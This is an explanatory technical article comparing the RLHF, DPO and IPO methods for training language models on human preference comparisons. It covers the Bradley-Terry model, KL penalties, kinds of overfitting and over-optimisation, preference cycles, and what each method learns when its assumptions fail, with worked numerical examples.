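# RLHF, DPO and IPO compared: overfitting and dependence on the Bradley-Terry model

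## What do RLHF, DPO and IPO do with human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) are methods for training a language model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers apply them after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. A pretrained model can continue a text in rude, false or useless ways, and preference training makes better continuations more likely.

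Comparisons are popular because people find them easy to give. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported that people struggled to give a text a consistent numerical score, and that comparisons were almost as useful for training.

RLHF is the oldest of the three methods. DPO appeared in May 2023 as a simpler way to pursue the same goal, and IPO followed later that year. The paper that introduced IPO, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), argues that RLHF and DPO are vulnerable to overfitting because both turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Judging that argument requires knowing what each method does with a comparison and which kind of "overfitting" is meant, since the word has at least three meanings in this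 literature.

### From a comparison to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline. The other suggests saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. A human labeller prefers the polite one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair.

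A preference pair records which of two responses a labeller preferred, but not how much better that response is or whether another labeller would have agreed. Labellers often disagree. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely known RLHF model, agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

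The Bradley-Terry model fills the gap with an assumption. Each response y to a prompt has a score r(y), and the chance that one response wins a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The formulas omit the prompt for simplicity, since each comparison concerns a single prompt. Suppose the polite email has a score of 1.5 and the rude one a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the polite email should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, but no finite difference gives exactly 100%.

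The formula can also be used to calculate the score difference from the share of labellers who prefer each answer. If 80% prefer the polite email, the difference must be log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, which is the log-odds of that email winning. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the predicted preference, because the formula uses only the difference. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, a comparison that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*.

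The formula above can be derived from a model of human choice in which each labeller perceives a response's true score plus some random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the winning probabilities match the formula exactly. This model may or may not fit real labellers. In particular, a single score per response cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

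### Policies and the KL penalty

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model can therefore be treated as a policy, written π, that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over all possible responses. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training. It has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good example answers.

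All three methods are meant to keep the trained policy near the reference policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π, π_ref) = the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π

If the policies are identical, the KL divergence is zero. Suppose that only two responses exist and that the reference policy gives each of them 50%. A trained policy that gives them 90% and 10% has a KL divergence of 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The KL penalty is this number multiplied by β, a positive constant that the developer sets. A large β makes movement away from the reference expensive. (Azar and colleagues write τ for the same constant.)

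Ziegler and colleagues kept the policy close to the original model so that its output would stay varied and, in their style tasks, coherent and on topic. Their other reason matters more for overfitting. Scores learned from human comparisons are reliable only for responses that resemble the compared ones, and a policy that moves far from the original model starts producing other kinds of responses.

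### RLHF: fit a reward model, then optimise against it

RLHF uses the comparisons once, to build an automatic judge, and then trains the policy against that judge.

The judge is the reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers typically make it from a copy of the language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a number. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, its loss on a preference pair is

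−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the labeller's actual choice. If the reward model scores the polite email one point above the rude one, the loss is 0.31. It rises to 0.69 if the scores are equal and to 1.31 if the polite email scores one point lower. Minimising the average loss over all pairs gives the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters on about 33,000 prompts. Their labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

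In the second stage the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so as to maximise

average r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

RLHF uses a reinforcement learning algorithm because sampling discrete tokens breaks the chain of derivatives that ordinary training relies on. The algorithm has usually been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. The reward model scores the new responses, so no human needs to look at them. The second stage of InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the policy's progress depended on how well the reward model scored text that no labeller had compared.

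The method began outside language, when Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward to people's choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a KL penalty taken from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. For writing in a given style, 5,000 human choices were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. InstructGPT then made the method standard. Labellers preferred its largest version to GPT-3, the model it started from, in about 85% of comparisons.

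### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

RLHF is laborious because it involves several networks and a reinforcement-learning loop that repeatedly generates text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a little algebra can remove both the reward model and the loop.

The algebra begins with the objective of RLHF's second stage. For any scores r, one policy maximises it:

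π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy, which we call the tilted policy, is the best because the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and the tilted policy. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's score. If two responses start at 50% each and their scores differ by 1, the better response's probability rises to 52.5% when β = 10, 73% when β = 1, and more than 99.99% when β = 0.1.

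In practice nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the formula can be turned round, so that the score appears in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in the difference Z cancels. What remains is

r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) = βh, where h = log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))

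The quantity h is the log-ratio gap. It measures how much more the trained policy favours the chosen over the rejected response than the reference policy does. Putting βh in place of the score difference in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(βh)

Suppose the reference policy gives the polite email a log-probability of −40 and the rude one −38, and training changes these to −39 and −41. The polite email has gained 1 and the rude one has lost 3, so h = 4. With β = 0.1, the implied chance that the polite email wins is σ(0.4), about 60%, and the loss is 0.51. Before training, h was 0 and the loss was 0.69. The gap would also be 4 if both log-probabilities had fallen, to −45 and −47. Something like this does happen in DPO training. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes both probabilities falling, with the rejected response's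 falling further.

The DPO loss contains no KL term, and β appears only as a multiplier of h. The loss uses only the two responses in each recorded pair, whereas RLHF keeps scoring new responses from the current policy during training. Zeng and colleagues regard this as the main practical difference between the methods. They warn that DPO can go wrong when the comparisons have poor coverage, meaning that they don't represent well the responses the trained policy might produce.

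DPO's simplicity quickly made it popular. In the original experiments on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with PPO. Lambert lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models later trained with DPO or a variant of it.

### IPO: a fixed target for the gap

IPO keeps DPO's set-up, with the same preference pairs, the same reference policy and no reward model, and changes the loss to

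(h − 1/(2β))²

This is the squared error between h and a target, which is 5 when β = 0.1 and 0.5 when β = 1. In the example above, where h = 4 and β = 0.1, the IPO loss is 1 and further training widens the gap a little. If h rises to 7, the IPO loss rises to 4 and training narrows the gap again. The DPO loss falls from 0.51 to 0.40 over the same change, and training keeps widening the gap.

Azar and colleagues derived the squared-error loss above from the goal of maximising the trained policy's average win rate minus the usual KL penalty. The win rate is the chance that the policy's response is preferred to one drawn from μ, the distribution from which the compared responses were sampled. The derivation does not use Bradley-Terry scores.

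Published β values for IPO are not always directly comparable, because papers write the loss differently. Several later works, including the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), write it as (βh − 1)², which puts the target at 1/β. A run with β = 0.1 in that notation has the same target as a run with β = 0.05 in the notation of Azar and colleagues.

| | RLHF | DPO | IPO |
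|---|---|---|---|
| What is trained | A reward model, then the policy | The policy | The policy |
| Fresh responses during training | Yes, in the second stage | No | No |
| Loss or objective | Reward model: −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). Policy: maximise average r(y) − β × KL | −log σ(βh) | (h − 1/(2β))² |
| Target for h on one pair | The reward model's score difference divided by β | None: a larger h always lowers the loss | 1/(2β) |

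The last row describes a pair with only one judgement, as is often the case in preference datasets for language models. If several labellers judge the same pair and disagree, DPO also has a finite target. If 80% of them prefer the same response, the DPO loss is lowest where βh equals the log-odds, 1.39, so with β = 0.1 the best h is about 13.9.

### Three things called overfitting

Azar and colleagues use "overfitting" to mean that training fits the preference pairs at the expense of the KL penalty. "Unbounded fitting" is a clearer name, because training keeps widening the log-ratio gap without limit, whatever the value of β. This can be shown mathematically from the loss and the data, but that doesn't establish whether the resulting model writes worse text. Azar and colleagues checked their reasoning on small artificial problems with at most four possible responses, and did not train a language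 model.

Over-optimisation occurs when the true quality of the text falls while the policy moves further from the reference and the training objective still improves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised policies against those. As the policy's KL divergence from the reference grew, the true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Adding a KL penalty made the policy stop earlier, but at any given distance from the reference the true score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend on their training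 settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence allowed, up to a ceiling that depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing more divergence than the comparisons can support risks over-optimisation.

DPO and IPO have no separate reward model whose score could rise misleadingly, so the definition of over-optimisation has to be adapted for them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a baseline's, and plotted this judged win rate against the KL divergence. They count a curve that rises and then falls as over-optimisation.

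In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it does well on the comparisons it trained on and badly on comparisons held back for testing. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, their reward model overfit in a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step fixed this and considerably improved accuracy on held-out comparisons.

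These three things do not always occur together, and the evidence on RLHF, DPO and IPO does not all concern the same one. The mathematical argument against DPO is about unbounded fitting. Experiments with language models mostly look for over-optimisation, and studies of reward models often report accuracy on held-out comparisons. In the supervised stage that precedes RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one pass through the data, yet further passes improved the ratings that people gave to the model's answers. Among DPO models, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found little or no relation between how accurately a model ranked the responses in preference pairs and how often GPT-4 preferred its output.

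A bounded loss does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation either. IPO's target for h is finite, but with β = 0.01 it is 50, which means multiplying the odds of the chosen over the rejected response by e⁵⁰, a 22-digit number. The quality of the text could start to fall long before a policy reaches that target.

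## What do RLHF and DPO learn when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong?

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities of preferring A to B and B to C determine the probability of preferring A to C. The score difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. Score differences are log-odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. If labellers prefer A to B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If they also prefer B to C 80% of the time, the model implies odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, a probability of about 94%.

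Suppose labellers actually prefer A to C only 80% of the time. Their preferences are still rational, since A is the favourite and C comes last, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three percentages.

The 94% figure depends on assuming Gumbel noise in labellers' judgements. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, consider normally distributed noise instead. With that noise, the same two 80% preferences would imply that labellers prefer A to C a little over 95% of the time.

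Models that compare scores in this way share a weaker requirement called strong stochastic transitivity, described in the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. Cycles always violate this requirement. In the example, a win rate of 80% for A over C would satisfy it, but 70% would not.

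Fang and colleagues also count how much the Bradley-Terry model restricts the preferences it can represent. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so a full description of people's preferences needs 45 probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model computes all 45 from nine free parameters, since only the differences between the ten scores matter.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition under which scores can reproduce a set of preferences. Let P(y, y′) be the share of preference pairs in which y is the chosen response and y′ the rejected one. Suitable scores exist if and only if there is a positive function g such that, for every pair that labellers compared,

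P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = g(y) / g(y′)

The score is then the logarithm of g. The odds around any closed loop of comparisons must therefore multiply to 1. The example with three 80% preferences breaks this condition, because going from A to B to C and back to A gives 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4. A cycle in which each response beats the next 80% of the time also breaks it, since the product is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

Suitable scores always exist if a developer draws the chosen response from one distribution and the rejected response independently from another. This happens when the chosen responses come from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model, with no labeller involved. A response's score is then the logarithm of how much more likely the strong model is to write it than the weak one, which may not be what people care about.

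The condition applies only to pairs that somebody compared. Sun and colleagues point out that each response in typical preference data appears in only one comparison. By contrast, the 130 models in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare whole models, took part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. A dataset of separate pairs contains no loops, so it cannot show whether the labellers' preferences are cyclic. The Bradley-Terry assumption starts to matter when a network generalises from the compared pairs to other responses.

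### How often do real preferences break the rule?

Labellers do disagree. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, the two experts who judged an item gave different labels 50.1% of the time. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labellers each. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that labellers disagreed about which response was better in 24% of them, not counting pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

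The Bradley-Terry model allows for some labellers preferring the lower-scored response, but systematic disagreement can contradict it. Suppose a third of labellers rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can produce.

Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how labellers' preferences vary, three responses form such a cycle with at least some fixed probability. A larger set of responses contains more separate trios, so the chance of having no cycles shrinks towards zero.

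Most of the direct measurements of preference cycles come from AI judges, which developers also use to label preference pairs. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare the responses of three systems at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three systems were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23%.

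Other studies report very different numbers, partly because some count cyclic trios and others count the documents or preference profiles that contain at least one. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios across four AI judges, but 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one cyclic trio. *Close and Sort* (2026) examined ten judges' preferences among seven systems of similar ability. Between 29.5% and 40.25% of these preference profiles contained a cycle, with the lowest rate among the best systems. Seven systems form 35 trios, and a profile counts as cyclic if any one of them is. If every comparison were a coin toss, more than 99% of the profiles would contain a cycle.

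A cycle in single judgements is weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because the model predicts probabilities. Suppose three responses are equally good and each comparison is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such trios would form cycles even if the model held exactly. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles is close to a quarter, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the responses apart. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that judges are inconsistent mainly on close pairs, and cites earlier work in which ties accounted for 85% to 90% of violations.

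Xu and colleagues also tested more directly whether the odds multiply as the Bradley-Terry model requires. They used the judge's probabilities for two of the pairs in a trio to predict the third, then measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, which is zero if the odds multiply exactly. It averaged 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.26 to 0.27 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, they found no cycles among the 20 systems compared.

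Repeated judgements of the same pair can help separate noise from real violations. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between items, using four wordings of each question and both orders of presentation. The tasks covered jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many violations of strong stochastic transitivity a single noisy ranking could produce. The models produced significantly more in nearly every case, and the excess remained when the wording and order were held fixed.

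They propose that each model's answers mix several consistent rankings, much like the three groups of voters. A mixture often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. For human answers to the moral dilemmas, the best fit used the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture reduced to one ranking, so mixtures cannot explain all the violations.

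The Bradley-Terry model is therefore very unlikely to be exactly right. It is harder to tell how wrong it is for ordinary people comparing chatbot responses because, as *Whose Gold?* notes, few datasets keep several people's separate labels for the same pair. Violations on close pairs probably matter little, since choosing the slightly worse of two similar responses does little harm. Groups of labellers who want different things are a bigger worry.

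### The closest Bradley-Terry model

When no scores fit the preferences exactly, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the reward model's loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences, one for each compared pair. Each divergence measures how far the predicted preference is from the true one, and its weight is how often labellers compared that pair.

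The three 80% preferences show what this means. The table gives the best-fitting Bradley-Terry probabilities for two ways of collecting the data.

| | True preference | Fit if all pairs are equally common | Fit if A–C is ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 73% | 68% |
| B over C | 80% | 73% | 68% |
| A over C | 80% | 87% | 81% |

With equal weights, the error is spread over all three pairs. If most comparisons are between A and C, the model fits that pair closely and does worse on the other two. The labellers' opinions are the same in both columns, so the learned scores depend partly on how often the people collecting the data chose to compare each pair.

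Here the fitted scores at least rank the responses correctly. When preferences form a cycle, the ranking also depends on how the data is collected. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If the three pairs are weighted equally, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, and training leaves the policy at the reference. But if labellers never compare C with A, the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly and imply that A beats C 94% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. Leaving out a different pair would rank a different response first.

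The outcome is less arbitrary if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the sampling distribution. The fitted scores then rank responses by their average win rate, as IPO does.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so the Bradley-Terry model isn't necessary. That is true if the reward model is only used to pick the best of several responses, but in RLHF and DPO with a KL penalty, the size of the score difference also determines how far the policy moves from the reference policy. In the first fit in the table, the scores of neighbouring responses differ by 0.97. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third, the best policy gives A 66%, B 25% and C 9%. If the scores exactly matched the 80% preferences for A over B and B over C, A would get 76%.

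### RLHF and DPO make the same error

DPO has no reward model, but it is no less exposed than RLHF to a bad assumption about scores. Azar and colleagues prove in the appendix to the IPO paper that ideal RLHF and ideal DPO learn the same policy whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds, provided the reward model's loss has a minimiser.

The proof uses the fact that any scores r determine a tilted policy, the one that maximises average score minus the KL penalty. For that policy, βh equals the score difference on every pair, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss for r. Conversely, any policy π is the tilted policy for the scores β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

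If r has the lowest possible reward-model loss, then no policy has a lower DPO loss than the tilted policy for r. Otherwise, that policy's scores would have a lower reward-model loss than r, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't depend on where the preferences came from, so the two methods agree even when the preferences are cyclic.

In the example with three 80% preferences, therefore, DPO also gives A 66%, B 25% and C 9%. It learns the same compromise between incompatible preferences as RLHF, and the result depends in the same way on how often labellers compared each pair. If RLHF and DPO behave differently in practice, the Bradley-Terry assumption alone cannot explain the difference. The explanation must include something the proof assumes away, such as limited data, incomplete training or networks that cannot represent every policy.

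The proposition requires that a minimiser exists, which excludes pairs on which all the judgements agree, including any pair judged only once. For these pairs, the reward model's loss, like DPO's, has no finite minimiser unless something else limits the scores. The proposition therefore applies to underlying preferences in which either response could win, and does not directly cover most real datasets.

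Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods agree only under a further, implicit assumption: the policy that is optimal for RLHF must itself give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. In symbols, the reference policy must satisfy

log(π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻)) > −(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) / β

A reference policy that strongly favours the rejected response can violate this. In the example of the student's two emails, the reference policy gives log-probabilities of −40 for the polite email and −38 for the rude one, so it favours the rude one by about 7.4 to 1. If the polite email's true score is higher by 1 and β = 1, the optimal RLHF policy still favours the rude email, by 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.1, it would favour the polite one by a wide margin.

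Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when the condition fails. This contradicts Azar and colleagues' proposition, which the example supports. A score difference of 1 means 73% of labellers prefer the polite email. With labels in that proportion, the DPO loss is lowest at h = 1, which also leaves the rude email ahead by 2.7 to 1. DPO's derivation requires the policy to favour the polite email more than the reference policy does, but the rude email can still be more likely.

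The difference Yang and colleagues describe arises because they compare RLHF's finite target with a DPO loss in which the chosen response is always preferred. That loss has no minimiser, even if the reference policy satisfies their condition.

Their warning about the reference policy is still useful, but it applies to both methods. The DPO loss can fall without the model becoming more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues propose adding a margin to the loss to correct this. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, Llama 3 8B had a judged win rate of 32.6% when trained with their method, against 28.9% with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark, the difference was only about half a percentage point.

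### When the scores exist but the network cannot represent them

RLHF and DPO can still make errors even when people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, because the reward model or the policy may not be flexible enough to represent the true scores. The proof that the two methods are equivalent doesn't apply in that case, because it assumes that every set of scores has a matching policy that training can reach.

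In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out which method performs better in each case. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and judge a policy by its average true score minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | Both methods reach the best policy | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
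| Policy network cannot | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win; they tie if both networks can express the same score differences |

RLHF does better in the bottom-left case because its reward model learns the true scores, and its second stage then searches for the highest-value policy the network can represent. DPO searches for the policy whose implied scores best match the comparisons, which can be a different policy. In the top-right case, the reward model's error carries over to RLHF's second stage, while DPO avoids this error because it has no separate reward model.

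Collecting new comparisons does not always fix DPO. Shi and colleagues also studied online DPO, which draws fresh responses during training and has them labelled. It can still do worse than RLHF in the bottom-left case, but it can beat both RLHF and standard DPO when both networks fall short and can express the same score differences.

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too limited for its task. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, so the probability of each token has to reflect the scores of all the endings that could follow, weighted by how likely the reference policy is to write them. This would explain why a small reward model often works well enough. For example, InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as its reward model.

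Shi and colleagues checked the predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing reward model as the source of true scores. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and its output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. It also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. The experiments were small and used three random seeds. They show that the effects can occur in a language model, but they don't measure how large the effects are in current models.

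*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of how badly DPO can go wrong in the bottom-left case. It has three responses, called best, good and worst, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and supply unlimited data. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

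The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

good: e^θ, best: e^(−θ), worst: 1

Raising θ makes the good response more likely and the best one less likely, and lowering θ does the opposite. The scores implied by the policy are βθ for the good response, −βθ for the best and 0 for the worst. No value of θ therefore raises both the good and the best responses relative to the worst, although both have higher true scores.

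Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the good response and the worst one. Labellers prefer the good response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. DPO can match this almost exactly by setting βθ = 1. But the implied score of the best response then falls to −1, so the policy ranks the good response above the best one, with an implied 88% chance of being preferred to it, when the true figure is 27%.

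Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large β. The effect is easier to see with β = 1:

| | Good | Best | Worst | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons good–worst | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with accurate scores | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

DPO has made the policy worse than it was before training, even though every pair is labelled correctly. As in Pukdee and colleagues' result, the fit is a projection weighted by the number of comparisons, but here it is onto the scores that the policy can express. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO moves the policy in the right direction. RLHF avoids the problem because its reward model can learn all three scores, whichever pair is most common, and the second stage then lowers θ because this raises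 the expected reward.

Gopalan and colleagues argue that the problem shown with a one-parameter policy also arises in real language models, because even billions of parameters are few compared with the number of possible prompts and responses. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implied score of each response in the training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The improvement is consistent with their explanation, but the offsets could also help for other reasons, such as making it less necessary for the policy to fit every training pair.

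## Is IPO free of assumptions about preferences?

Papers often present IPO as the method that avoids the Bradley-Terry model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls it "preference model free". In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) extend IPO to training with safety constraints because they want to avoid structural assumptions about human preferences.

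IPO's goal is free of assumptions about preferences because it is based on each response's average win rate, which is defined even if people's preferences are cyclic. But minimizing IPO's loss achieves this goal only if the compared responses are sampled in a particular way, and the goal itself changes with the sampling distribution. Like the Bradley-Terry model, IPO also reduces people's preferences to one number per response.

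### One objective for all three methods

Azar and colleagues begin with an objective that is meant to cover RLHF, DPO and IPO. Let p(y beats y′) be the share of people who prefer y to y′. The developer chooses a function Ψ (the Greek letter psi) that never decreases, and the policy maximises

average Ψ(p(y beats y′)) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy and y′ from the sampling distribution μ. Averaging over y′ leaves one score for each y:

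g(y) = average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) over responses y′ drawn from μ

The problem then has the same form as RLHF's second stage, with g in place of the reward. Its solution is the tilted policy for g, which is π_ref(y) multiplied by exp(g(y)/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant that is the same for every response. The constant doesn't affect the best policy, so the objective gives the same policy as RLHF and DPO.

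This step needs the preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. When no scores fit the preferences exactly, RLHF and DPO find the closest fit, which is generally not the averaged log-odds. Azar and colleagues' formula for the DPO policy is then not exact, which matters for their four-response example below.

Azar et al. object to the log-odds because it magnifies differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Raising a win probability from 98% to 99% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO replaces the log-odds with the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so an increase of one percentage point counts the same at every win probability. The score g(y) is then the average win rate, written w(y) from here on.

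### From win rates to a squared loss

A developer could estimate w(y) for every response and use it as the reward in RLHF. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both the estimation and the reinforcement learning, so they looked for a loss that works directly on preference pairs.

The tilted policy for w satisfies a simple equation for any two responses. Extending the log-ratio gap h to any ordered pair, so that it measures how much training has favoured y over y′, the equation is

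h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / β

One way to find this policy is to minimise the average squared error between the two sides, with y and y′ both drawn from μ:

average of (h(y, y′) − (w(y) − w(y′)) / β)²

The minimum is zero, and the tilted policy reaches it. But the formula still contains win rates that nobody knows. A dataset only records judgements, so let I be 1 if the labeller preferred y and 0 if the labeller preferred y′. IPO puts I in place of the difference in win rates:

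average of (h(y, y′) − I/β)²

For a single pair, this substitution looks wrong. In the previous section's example, labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 80% of the time. If all three are equally likely under μ, and a response compared with itself counts as winning 50% of the time, A has an average win rate of 70% and B has 50%. The difference between these win rates is 0.2, but the average of I for A against B is 0.8.

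The errors cancel when the average runs over all pairs. Expanding the two squares shows that they differ only in the term that multiplies h, apart from constants. Write u(y) for log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), so that h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′). The average of h × I then splits into two parts:

- In the part with u(y), the opponent y′ is a fresh draw from μ, so the average of I is w(y).
- In the part with u(y′), the opponent is y, and the average of I is 1 − w(y′).

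Since y and y′ have the same distribution, the two parts combine into the average of u(y) × (2w(y) − 1). Multiplying out h × (w(y) − w(y′)) and taking the average gives the same result, because the average of w over μ is always one half. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant and have the same minimiser.

The last step uses each recorded judgement twice. Read with the chosen response first, a pair contributes (h − 1/β)². Read the other way round, it contributes h². The average of the two is

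(h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The first term is the IPO loss, and the second is constant. The IPO target of 1/(2β) is halfway between the targets under the two readings, 1/β and zero.

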